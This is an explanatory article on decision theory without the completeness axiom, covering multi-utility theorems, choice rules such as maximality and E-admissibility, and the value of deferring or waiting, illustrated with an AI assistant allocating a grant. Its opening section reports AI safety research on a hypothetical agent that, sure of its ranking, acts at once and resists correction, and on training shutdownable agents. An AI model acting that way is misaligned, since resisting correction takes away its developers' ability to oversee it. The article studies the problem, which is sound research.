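# Incomplete preferences and deferred choice: will an AI agent that cannot rank its options leave them open for its developer?

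## What incomparable options and deferred choices are

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. It describes an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) that gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms chooses as if it were doing this calculation. One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Economists and philosophers have long asked what remains of the theory without completeness. AI safety researchers now ask this too, because an AI agent that cannot rank its options might leave them open for the developers who build and oversee it.

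This interest comes from a worry about agents that are sure of their ranking. Suppose an AI assistant ranks one plan above another and expects that its developer may tell it to follow the other. In the assistant's view, letting the developer decide risks a worse result, so it has a reason to act at once and to resist correction afterwards. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss a game in which a robot can act, defer to a human or do nothing. The robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. How widely the worry applies is open to dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it avoids following a human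 order along the way.

*The Shutdown Problem* proposes training agents to lack a preference between any two courses of events that differ in length, so that they have no stake in when someone switches them off. Thornley (2025) develops this idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

### The four axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which are lists of outcomes, each with a probability. A sure outcome is a lottery with one entry. An agent "weakly prefers" X to Y if it prefers X or is indifferent between them.

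- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, weakly prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble that yields X with some probability, and otherwise Z, to the same gamble with Y in the place of X.

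Transitivity and independence govern how the agent's judgements fit together, while completeness requires the agent to have a judgement about every pair of options. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were wary of completeness and asked readers to accept the picture of an all-embracing system of preferences "for the moment", in a passage that Cailloux and Destercke (2017) quote in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*.

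### A clinic and a school

An AI assistant must spend a grant on either a clinic (A) or a school (B). It scores each project on a health standard, which gives the most weight to gains in health, and an education standard, which gives the most weight to gains in learning. The clinic scores A = (10, 2) and the school scores B = (2, 10), with the health score first. The assistant uses a test called unanimity, preferring one project to another only if the preferred project scores at least as high on both standards and higher on at least one.

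Neither project beats the other on both standards, so the assistant is either indifferent between them or has no ranking of them. A single choice between A and B cannot show which, but a small improvement to one of them can. Suppose a donor adds equipment to the clinic, raising its scores to (11, 3). The improved clinic, A+, beats the original on both standards, so an assistant that was indifferent between the original clinic and the school would prefer A+ to the school. This assistant does not, because A+ scores only 3 on the education standard and the school scores 10. The clinic and the school are therefore incomparable, and some authors say that there is a preferential gap between them. The gap is wide, since A+ would need eight more points on the education standard to beat the school.

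Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, trace it to a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and to Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, and the musical career would still not be better if the legal one were slightly less successful. The paper also shows that the version with an improvement needs the premise that if A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then A+ is better than B. With this premise, the judgements imply that A and B are incomparable. Without it, they are compatible with a complete ranking that contains no cycle of strict preference, but in which B is exactly as good as both A and A+ even though A+ is better than A.

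So the argument does not establish incomparability for someone whose indifference is loose, for instance because "better" is too vague to settle small differences. Not everyone who accepts the argument concludes that there is a gap, either. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that options like the two careers are "on a par", a positive relation beyond better, worse and equally good. The grant example is simpler because the assistant's preferences are defined by agreement between the two standards. It would be indifferent only if the options scored equally on both, and they do not.

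### Waiting, handing over and falling back

The assistant need not fund either project today, and the literature uses "deferral" for several things it might do instead.

It might wait to learn more, keeping the grant in the bank while it surveys the district, and then decide. Cailloux and Destercke report a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to use this kind of postponement to detect incomparability. On their proposal, a person who pays a small price to postpone a decision reveals that she could not rank the options.

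The assistant might hand the choice to its developer, whose later decision is called the resolution. The assistant may still steer, meaning it tries to influence the resolution. For example, it could show the developer only the reports that favour the clinic, or make it impossible for her to decide at all.

Or it might fall back on a default, a rule such as "repeat last year's grant". Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, compare criminal courts, which acquit whenever the prosecution fails to prove guilt, with civil courts, which have no obvious default and must find for one party or the other on weaker grounds. Following a default is not deferral, since a court that acquits has decided the case. But to an observer, an assistant that leaves the money unspent because its default is to do nothing can look the same as one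 that is waiting for a survey or for its developer. This is why doing nothing and deferring to the human are separate moves in the game that Benavoli and colleagues discuss.

### What the two standards stand for

The pair of scores can also be read in two ways. On one reading, the standards are rival hypotheses, and the assistant does not know which one is right. The developer may, for example, have a definite aim that she has not told the assistant. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods in which an analyst who knows a few of a client's preferences keeps every ranking consistent with them and draws only the conclusions that all of these rankings share. If two options remain unranked, it is because the analyst does not yet know enough about the client's preferences.

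On the other reading, both standards are right. Health and education both matter, and there is no exchange rate between them to discover. Cailloux and Destercke find this reading in the "outranking" methods of decision analysis, and give an example with three criteria. One option counts as at least as good as another if it matches or beats it on at least two criteria and does not trail by two or more points on any. If two options score (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), neither counts as at least as good as the other, because the first wins on only one criterion and the second trails by two points on the third. This holds even though everyone knows all the scores and the rule.

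If the standards are read as hypotheses, not knowing which one is right doesn't by itself make the assistant's preferences incomplete. Let p be its probability that the health standard is right, and treat the scores as utilities on a common scale. The clinic is then worth 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and the school 10 − 8p. At p = 1/2 both are worth 6, so the assistant is indifferent between them and prefers the improved clinic, which is worth 7. Its preferences are incomplete only if it has a set of probabilities instead of a single value of p, which is known as having imprecise probabilities. If that set includes every value from 0.4 to 0.6, the school beats the improved clinic by 6.8 to 6.2 at p = 0.4, and the improved clinic wins by 7.8 to 5.2 at p = 0.6.

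*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012), an economics paper, draws a related distinction between indecisiveness in beliefs, represented by a set of probabilities, and indecisiveness in tastes, represented by a set of utility functions. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) gives conditions under which the second kind of representation, called a multi-utility representation, exists. A set of utility functions can represent a lasting conflict of values, but Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) suggest in *Constructive Decision Theory* that it may also express a person's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through.

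Whether the assistant defers depends heavily on whether the standards are rival hypotheses or are both right. Suppose that they are rival hypotheses and that the developer knows which is right. If the assistant hands her the choice, she funds the clinic if the health standard is right and the school if the education standard is. Handing over then scores 10 either way, and (10, 10) beats both projects by unanimity. Waiting for a survey that would reveal the right standard does as well, minus the cost of the survey. Suppose instead that both standards are right. Then there is no hidden fact for the developer to draw on, and if she is as likely to pick one project as the other, handing over has expected scores of (6, 6). That is worse than the clinic for health but better for education, and worse than the school for education but better for health. The assistant therefore cannot rank handing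 over against funding either project itself, so it may or may not hand over.

So an agent has no reason to defer merely because A and B are incomparable. Waiting for information and handing the choice to a human are further options with their own scores, and the later results on both depend on where those scores come from.

### Whether rationality demands completeness

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a utility theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but without their assumption that any two alternatives are comparable. Aumann thought this assumption, called completeness, was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. All of them describe real people inaccurately to some degree, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, some are so complex that she would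 rather not decide, and others she can judge only roughly. Aumann imagined someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, and prefers the gamble when the chances are reversed, but will not name the exact odds at which the two are equally good. The standard axioms imply that he has such a break-even point, but it is difficult to see what mistake he makes by lacking one.

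There is also experimental evidence against the claim that people have complete preferences, though it doesn't settle whether they ought to. In an experiment by Tversky and colleagues that Cailloux and Destercke describe, subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 subjects who simply chose, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12 per cent of cases. If people already had a complete ranking, both methods should have revealed it. This argument assumes that preferences should stay the same when the procedure changes, so a defender of completeness can still restrict the theory to one procedure, as some psychologists do.

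The standard reply to Aumann is that people always choose in the end. A shopper offered two options will take one of them or neither, and taking neither is also a choice. If "preference" just means what an agent chooses, completeness is almost true by definition. Gilboa and colleagues take this reply seriously, even though they think it can be more rational to stay silent than to pretend to know. They warn that a carefully reasoned ranking with gaps may have little to do with the decisions people eventually make. Nothing in such a ranking would rule out cyclic decisions, in which people could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

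They answer with two rankings. The first is incomplete and contains the preferences that the decision maker can convince others are right. The second is complete and guides what she does, and others cannot convince her that the preferences in it are wrong. In the version that Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) published under the same title, the two rankings are linked by a rule called Default to Certainty, under which she takes the sure option unless she can show that the uncertain one is at least as good. Given some further axioms, she then ranks every option by its worst expected utility over her set of probabilities.

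Completing the ranking in this way violates independence, which requires a gamble between two equally good options to be no better than either. In the grant example, if the standards are rival hypotheses and the assistant has no information about which is right, it judges each project by its worst case. The clinic and the school both have a worst case of 2, so the assistant is now indifferent between them rather than unable to rank them, and it prefers the improved clinic, with a worst case of 3, to the school. But a fair coin toss between the clinic and the school has an expected score of 6 on either standard, so the assistant prefers the toss to either project alone. Gilboa and colleagues defend this violation of independence because the gamble hedges against uncertainty, though they allow that judging everything by its worst case is extreme.

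Forced choices can also give a misleading picture of a person's preferences. Developers commonly train language models on the judgements of people who compare two answers and must name the better one. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a person who finds the answers incomparable may pick at random and reverse herself when she sees the same pair again. A system that treats each pick as a preference will then model her as irrational.

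So the reply establishes only that an agent with gaps in its ranking needs some way of choosing, not that an agent that chooses has a ranking. Gilboa and colleagues observe that no single choice between two options can refute completeness, but several choices together can count against it. Suppose the assistant funds the clinic rather than the school, and on another occasion funds the school rather than the improved clinic. It also prefers the improved clinic to the original. No complete and transitive ranking that stays the same between the two occasions fits all three facts.

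## What the representation theorems prove, and what they leave to a choice rule

Incomplete preferences can still be described in terms of utility. Economists look for such descriptions by proving representation theorems, which show that every agent satisfying certain axioms has preferences of a certain numerical form. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, assumes that preferences are complete. Economists have developed two alternatives for agents whose preferences are not. One uses a single utility function that agrees with all the agent's preferences but also ranks options that the agent does not. The other uses a set of utility functions and leaves those options unranked.

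### One function that respects the ranking

Aumann took the single-function approach in 1962. He looked for a utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers it, and gives two lotteries equal expected utility whenever the agent is indifferent between them. An agent can choose by maximising such a function. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that the agent will then prefer no other available option to the one it chose, since a preferred option would have a higher expected utility.

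In the grant example, the sum of the two scores is a function of this kind. It puts the improved clinic, at 11 + 3 = 14, above the school, at 12. But the health score plus three times the education score also respects all the assistant's preferences, and puts the school, at 32, above the improved clinic, at 20. The assistant has no ranking of the two. Someone who knew only one of these functions could not tell which of its rankings the assistant shared. Dubra and colleagues consider this a major disadvantage of Aumann's approach.

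In 1964, Aumann published a correction saying that one of the theorems in his paper was false as stated, but holds if finitely many linear functions define the ranking or if the agent's preferences satisfy a stronger continuity assumption. Dubra and colleagues later proved that under their own continuity axiom, a function of Aumann's kind always exists for lotteries over a finite list of prizes and over some infinite sets, such as all amounts of money between zero and a million dollars.

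### A set of functions that reproduces the ranking

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned another possibility in 1944, a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not develop it, and Aumann wrote that he could not see how to work it out. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells did so in an unpublished paper of 1998, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok in a paper that appeared in 2004. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for a finite list of outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

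p is weakly preferred to q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. The theorem also assumes that the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself. This is the multi-utility representation, and the condition on the right is the unanimity test. The assistant's preferences have this form by construction, with the health and education scores as U. The theorem shows that the same is true of any agent that satisfies the axioms. For some set of utility functions, the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second. If the agent's preferences are also complete, one function is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

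*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) shows that the requirement for the panel to be unanimous comes from transitivity. The theorem needs no special assumption about how an undecided agent thinks. If an agent's preferences satisfy only independence, they correspond to a collection of groups of utility functions, and the agent weakly prefers p to q when every group contains at least one function that ranks p at least as high as q. If the preferences are also continuous and transitive, each group can consist of a single function, so every function has to agree. If they are instead continuous and complete, but perhaps not transitive, any two groups must have a member in common.

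### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow with three outcomes. Suppose the assistant can also return the grant to the donor. This safe default, C, scores 5 on both standards. A lottery is now a list of three probabilities, for the clinic, the school and C. Replacing one lottery with another shifts probability between the outcomes. For example, replacing a certain return of the grant with a fair coin toss between the clinic and the school is the shift (1/2, 1/2, −1).

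Independence implies that the agent's preference depends only on the shift, not on the lottery it starts from. Nau (2006) gives a short argument in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose that the shift from q to p is the same as the shift from s to r, so that p − q = r − s. Then p + s = q + r, so an even gamble between p and s is the same lottery as an even gamble between q and r. By independence, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers the even gamble between p and r to the even gamble between q and r. We can replace the gamble between q and r with the one between p and s, since they are the same lottery. Both gambles now include p, and independence lets us remove it, so the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers r to s. Gambles with unequal odds extend the argument to shifts that have the same direction but different sizes.

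The agent's preferences can therefore be described by a set of good shifts in probability. Any positive multiple of a good shift is good and, by transitivity, so is the sum of two good shifts. Such a set is called a convex cone, and with three outcomes it is a wedge in a plane. The assistant's wedge contains the shifts that take probability from returning the grant and divide it between the clinic and the school in any ratio from 3:5 to 5:3. At 3:5, the resulting lottery has an expected health score of 5, the same as returning the grant, and an expected education score of 7. A shift entirely to the clinic lies outside the wedge because it would lower the education score from 5 to 2.

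For each shift outside the wedge, one can draw a straight line through the origin (a hyperplane when there are more outcomes) that separates the shift from the wedge. Drawing this line amounts to giving each outcome a number, and these numbers are a utility function. The excluded shift lowers this function's expected value, but no good shift does. Collecting one function for every excluded shift gives a panel under which a shift is good exactly when it lowers none of the expected values. For the assistant, the two edges of the wedge are enough. The expected health score does not change along the 3:5 edge, and the expected education score does not change along the 5:3 edge, so the edges give back the two standards.

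### What the set leaves open, and what continuity adds

Many different panels produce the same preferences. Rescaling a function or adding a constant to it changes nothing, as in ordinary utility theory. Nor does adding a weighted average of the existing members, because the average ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every member does. Dubra and colleagues prove that these are essentially the only changes that preserve the preferences. Two panels represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone once all constant functions are added. A panel of health and education therefore gives the same preferences as one that also includes every weighted average of the two. Pairwise comparisons cannot show which panel an agent has, and this limits methods that try to learn several utilities from choice data.

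Continuity ensures that the wedge includes its edges. Without them, the separating line might not exist. Dubra and colleagues require that if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to its counterpart in another, and both sequences converge, then it weakly prefers the first limit to the second. An assistant that puts health first and uses education only to break ties violates this requirement. It might compare the school, at (2, 10), with a gamble between the clinic, at (10, 2), and a poor project, at (2, 2). If the clinic has any chance at all, the gamble has the higher expected health score, so the assistant prefers it. When that chance falls to zero, the health scores tie and the assistant prefers the school. Expected utilities change gradually with the probabilities, so no panel can reproduce this reversal.

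The continuity axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's list is a different condition, and the assistant with two standards violates it. Take three projects scoring (10, 3), (10, 2) and (9, 2), in order of preference. The axiom requires some gamble between the best and the worst to beat the middle one. But any gamble with a chance of the worst has an expected health score below the middle project's 10, so it cannot beat that project. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) gives an example showing that rankings by unanimity over separate standards satisfy this axiom only if there is just one standard. So one cannot delete completeness from the list and keep the other axioms unchanged.

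Evren uses a different form of continuity, under which a strict preference still holds after any small enough change in the probabilities. He obtains a panel in which every member gives a higher score to whichever option the agent strictly prefers. The panels of Dubra and colleagues need not have this property. For example, the health standard gives (10, 3) and (10, 2) the same score, although the assistant prefers (10, 3) for its higher education score.

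The choice of continuity axiom matters more when there are infinitely many outcomes, though this doesn't affect an assistant choosing from a short list of projects. McCarthy and colleagues study a weak axiom that concerns only what happens as the odds vary between two fixed lotteries. They prove that it guarantees a panel if the space of lotteries has a finite or countable number of dimensions, but that in every larger space some preferences satisfy the axiom and have no panel. This answered a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) proves further theorems for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes from a given set.

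### Several probabilities, or several of both

Much the same mathematics applies to gaps in belief. Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) drops completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Its agent has one utility function and a set of probability functions. The agent prefers one course of action to another if and only if the first has strictly higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. The assistant that treats its standards as rival hypotheses, and whose probabilities for the health standard range from 0.4 to 0.6, is such an agent.

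Things become harder when the agent is undecided about both facts and values. Each member of the panel then has both a probability function and a utility function, like an adviser with her own beliefs and tastes. Nau discusses an example from *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995), with two possible states of the world and three prizes. The worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. One adviser gives the first state a probability of 0.1 and the middle prize a utility of 0.1, and the other uses 0.3 and 0.4. If both advisers prefer one option to another, that option also has the higher average expected utility, so the separating-hyperplane argument admits the average to the panel. But the average doesn't match any possible adviser. It amounts to giving the first state a probability of 0.2 and valuing the middle prize at 0.325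 in that state and about 0.23 in the other, whereas an adviser has a single utility for each prize.

A set of genuine pairs therefore usually has gaps where the averages would be, and the simple geometric proof does not characterise it. Nau shows that the usual axioms without completeness guarantee only that the panel includes at least one genuine pair. Under the standard axiom for separating tastes from beliefs, an agent that prefers one prize to another given one event must also prefer it given any other event. An agent that leaves many options unranked has few such preferences to carry over, so the axiom adds few constraints. In one of Nau's examples, the axioms imply only that a certain lottery is worth at least 0.5, although its value is at least 0.564 under every pair consistent with the agent's preferences. He removes this discrepancy with a stronger axiom. Seidenfeld and colleagues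 keep weaker axioms and accept panels whose utilities are only "almost" independent of the state.

### Four rules for choosing

All these theorems describe preferences, and an agent with incomplete preferences may have none among the options it faces. According to Nau, an agent should choose an option that it prefers to the others, but it need not prefer the option it chooses. The assistant cannot rank any two of its options (the clinic, the school and returning the grant), so it needs a further rule to choose among them.

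To compare the rules, let w be the weight on the health standard and 1 − w the weight on education, where w ranges from 0 to 1. The clinic then scores 2 + 8w, the school scores 10 − 8w, and returning the grant scores 5.

| Rule | What it permits | Returning the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option that no other option beats by unanimity | Permitted, as are the clinic and the school |
| E-admissibility | Only options that score highest for at least one value of w | Forbidden |
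| Worst-case choice | Only options whose lowest score is as high as possible | Required |
| Status quo rule | The present arrangement, unless another option scores higher for every value of w | Required if the grant is unspent, forbidden if the clinic already has it |

Maximality permits returning the grant because neither project dominates it, since the clinic scores below 5 on education and the school scores below 5 on health. E-admissibility forbids returning the grant because, under every weighting, at least one project scores higher. The clinic scores at least 6 when w is 1/2 or more, and the school scores at least 6 when w is 1/2 or less. Worst-case choice selects returning the grant because its lowest score is 5, while each project's lowest score is 2.

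*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) credits maximality to Peter Walley, and E-admissibility to I. J. Good and Isaac Levi. The status quo rule comes from Bewley, who called it an inertia assumption. According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), he introduced it to prevent an agent with gaps in its preferences from making a series of mutually inconsistent decisions. The rule makes the outcome depend on which arrangement counts as the present one, which is not part of the agent's preferences.

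Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options. If the only alternative to returning the grant is funding the clinic, both rules permit returning it, because that scores highest when w is below 3/8. They also permit returning it if the only alternative is funding the school, because that scores highest when w is above 5/8. E-admissibility forbids returning the grant only when both projects are available. Whether it permits an option therefore depends on the whole menu, and Cailloux and Destercke observe that the rule does not give rise to an incomplete ordering of the options. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives separate axioms for the two rules, which both reduce to maximising expected utility when there is a single probability function.

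### For and against forbidding the default

Troffaes compares the rules with a coin whose probability of landing heads is somewhere between 28 and 70 per cent. An agent must choose one of six bets. E-admissibility permits three of them. Maximality permits the same three and a safe bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, and worst-case choice permits only the safe bet. Troffaes then gives a reason to prefer E-admissibility, which is that an agent can expect more than 2.35, whatever the probability of heads, by choosing at random between two of the other bets. One pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and the other pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. If the agent picks the first with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise picks the second, its expected payoff is 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

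A fair coin toss between the clinic and the school, at (6, 6), likewise beats returning the grant, at (5, 5). If the assistant can randomise freely, maximality forbids returning the grant too, and Troffaes shows that the two rules always permit the same options when every such mixture is available. Evren also considers a stricter test, which rules out any option that some mixture of the others beats. But the argument depends on the assistant abiding by the toss. Once the coin has selected the clinic, the assistant is again comparing (10, 2) with (5, 5), and its preferences give it no reason to fund the clinic rather than return the grant.

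The strength of the case against the default also depends on what the standards represent. If they are rival hypotheses, w is the probability that the health standard is right. An assistant that settled on any definite probability would fund one of the projects, so an assistant that returns the grant is choosing something it would reject whatever that probability was. If both standards are right, w has no correct value, and it is less clear why the assistant should have to choose as if it had one.

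E-admissibility also requires more information than the preferences contain. Suppose a joint project scores (7, 7). If the panel contains only the health and education standards, the clinic is best on one and the school on the other, so E-admissibility forbids the joint project. If the panel also includes the average of the two standards, the joint project scores 7 on it and the other two options score 6, so the rule permits the joint project. Both panels represent the same preferences. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, show that choices made by this rule distinguish between any two sets of probabilities, which comparisons of two options at a time cannot do. The panel used for the table above includes all the averages.

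Whether a rule permits the default, returning the grant, can also depend on the agent's beliefs. If the probability of the health standard lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the clinic and the school are each worth at least 5.2. Both then beat returning the grant at every probability in the range, so even maximality forbids the default. For maximality to permit it, the range must extend below 3/8 and above 5/8. Troffaes notes that under maximality and E-admissibility, narrowing the range can only remove options from the permitted set. Under worst-case choice, narrowing can also add options, and here it changes the permitted set from only the default to only the two projects.

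Handing the choice to the developer raises the same problem as returning the grant. In the earlier case where both standards are right, handing over scored (6, 6). If the delay lowers each score by half a point, handing over scores (5.5, 5.5). Maximality then permits the assistant to hand over, worst-case choice requires it, and E-admissibility forbids it, although the assistant's preferences are the same in all three cases. Bewley's rule makes the assistant hand over if the grant is unspent, since (5.5, 5.5) beats (5, 5), but not if it is already funding the clinic. If the assistant can toss a coin itself without delay, the toss beats handing over on both standards, so maximality too forbids handing over.

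## When waiting for information is required, permitted or ruled out

An assistant that does not know which standard is right could survey the district before it spends the grant. If its preferences are complete, a theorem settles whether a free survey is worth having. I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, note that Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage had anticipated it. If its preferences are incomplete, the answer depends on what the survey costs, whether it would settle the choice, and the rule the assistant uses to choose.

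### Good's theorem

Suppose that an agent must choose one action f from a finite list. Before it acts, it can learn which of several mutually exclusive events is true, for instance whether a survey favours health or education. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of f on the agent's present beliefs, EU(f | E) for its expected utility once the agent has learned E, and p(E) for the probability that it will learn E. In the form that Neth (2025) gives in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the theorem is

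Σ_E p(E) · max_f EU(f | E) ≥ max_f EU(f).

The left side is the value of learning first and then taking the best action given the new information. The right side is the value of acting now.

To prove this, let f* be the best action on present beliefs. The agent can still choose f* whatever it learns, so the best action after any piece of news is at least as good as f* is after the same news. This therefore also holds on average, and the average value of f* across the possible news is EU(f*). Learning is strictly better if some news that the agent thinks possible would make another action better than f*.

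In the grant example, if the health standard has a definite probability p of being right, the clinic is worth 2 + 8p and the school 10 − 8p. A survey that always identifies the right standard lets the assistant score 10, so the survey is worth the smaller of 8p and 8(1 − p), which is 4 points at even odds and 0.8 at p = 0.9. A less reliable survey may be worth nothing. Suppose p is 0.9 and the survey identifies the right standard 80 per cent of the time. If it favours education, p falls to about 0.69, and the clinic is still the better choice. Neither result would change the decision, so the assistant gains nothing by waiting.

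Good's theorem assumes that the information is free, meaning that learning it leaves the agent's options and their utilities unchanged. In Bradley and Steele's example of information that fails this condition, someone is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk, and a friend offers to name the murderer. The friend charges nothing, but learning the name would spoil the novel and so lower the utility of reading it. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its probabilities by the standard rule (conditionalisation), and is certain that it will do both.

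Neth doubts that advanced AI agents would have this certainty. Exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, and a machine that understands itself as a physical system has reason to think its updating might go wrong. In the case of the 80 per cent survey, if p is 0.9 and there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant will overreact to an unfavourable result and fund the school, the survey lowers its expected score by 0.04. The assistant therefore does better to refuse the survey, even though it maximises expected utility and the survey is free.

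### Keeping a menu open

An agent can also value open options without having a particular survey in mind. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences over menus from which the agent will later pick one item. An agent that knows what it will want later values a menu only as much as the best item on it, so a menu with both projects is no better than a menu with only the better one. Kreps instead assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu drawn from it, which allows the menu with both projects to be strictly better than either project alone.

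He proved that an agent of this kind, given a further consistency condition, chooses as if it were uncertain about its own future tastes. The value of a menu M is

V(M) = Σ_s max_{x in M} u_s(x),

where each s is a taste that the agent might turn out to have and u_s gives the utilities that go with it, scaled by the weight of that taste. If the assistant gives equal weight to a future taste for health and a future taste for education, each project alone is worth 6 and the menu with both is worth 10. This is the same sum as for the perfect survey at even odds, with the future taste in the place of the hidden standard.

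In Kreps's model, many different collections of possible future preferences fit the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space*, removed most of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries. The collection is then essentially unique, and each preference in it is an expected-utility preference. Their model also allows the agent to sometimes prefer commitment, as a dieter might prefer a menu without cake.

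In both models the agent's ranking of menus is complete, so wanting to keep options open is not in itself a sign of incomplete preferences.

### What links indecision to waiting

Several economists have nevertheless tried to connect the two. In *Incomplete preferences and the preference for flexibility*, Arlegi and Nieto start with a preference over single options that may be incomplete or even intransitive, and interpret the desire for more opportunities as a result of vagueness in that preference. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposed test for incomparability relies on the same connection, and in *Are preferences incomplete?* they run it in the laboratory with choices among menus.

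Kopylov (2009), in *Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion*, defines preference in terms of the option to wait. An agent "firmly" prefers f to g if it would choose f now even though it could postpone the choice until more information arrives. If it would rather postpone, it has no firm preference. Under Kopylov's axioms, firm preference amounts to unanimity over a set of probability functions, much as in Bewley's theory. He interprets the set as the beliefs the agent might hold by the time it decides. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. If someone will announce the proportions tomorrow, it makes sense to postpone choosing between a bet on red and a bet on green. There is no reason to postpone choosing between a bet on red and a bet on "green or blue", because the second bet wins with probability 2/3 whatever the announcement.

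Kopylov's agent also has a complete ranking for occasions when it cannot wait. It values an option at (1 − ε) times the option's expected utility on present beliefs plus ε times its lowest expected utility over the set, where ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the assistant now gives the two standards even odds but might become certain of either one. The clinic and the school are then each worth 6 − 4ε, and returning the grant is worth 5. If the assistant has to decide today, it funds a project if ε is below 1/4 and returns the grant if ε is above 1/4. If it can wait without loss, it has no firm preference among the three options in either case.

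When ε is zero, this assistant is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, and it postpones for the reason Good's theorem gives. Its firm preference has gaps because it expects to change its mind, even if it has no trouble comparing the projects today. Kopylov's theorem therefore shows how to infer an agent's possible future beliefs from its decisions to wait, if it expects information to arrive. It does not show that an agent unable to compare two options will wait.

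Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent that follows a rule called Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." The agent's underlying preferences over menus may be incomplete, and the rule helps to turn them into the complete ranking on which it acts. Under the usual independence and continuity axioms, if the agent is undecided about anything at all, it must weakly prefer larger menus everywhere, even where it has no doubts. It can therefore never strictly prefer to remove an option to avoid temptation. The theorem assumes that the agent leaves its options open when in doubt, and an agent with incomplete preferences need not adopt that rule.

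*On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) points out that most of this work assumes the agent expects to be able to rank its options by the time it makes the final choice. Postponing is useful only if this is so. The paper relates this assumption to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, where a ranking is still to come, and assertive incompleteness, where there is no ranking to find. In the grant example, the incompleteness is tentative if the standards are rival hypotheses that a survey could decide between, and assertive if both standards are right.

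Arlegi and colleagues argue that if the gap in an agent's preferences will remain, the agent may even dislike having the choice. They model an agent that would rather be given either of two incomparable options than have to choose between them. Regret or temptation cannot explain this preference, because an agent that fears being tempted by one option wants that particular option removed, whereas this agent would prefer to have either one removed. Their example is the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, who would surely have preferred not to have to decide which of her children would live.

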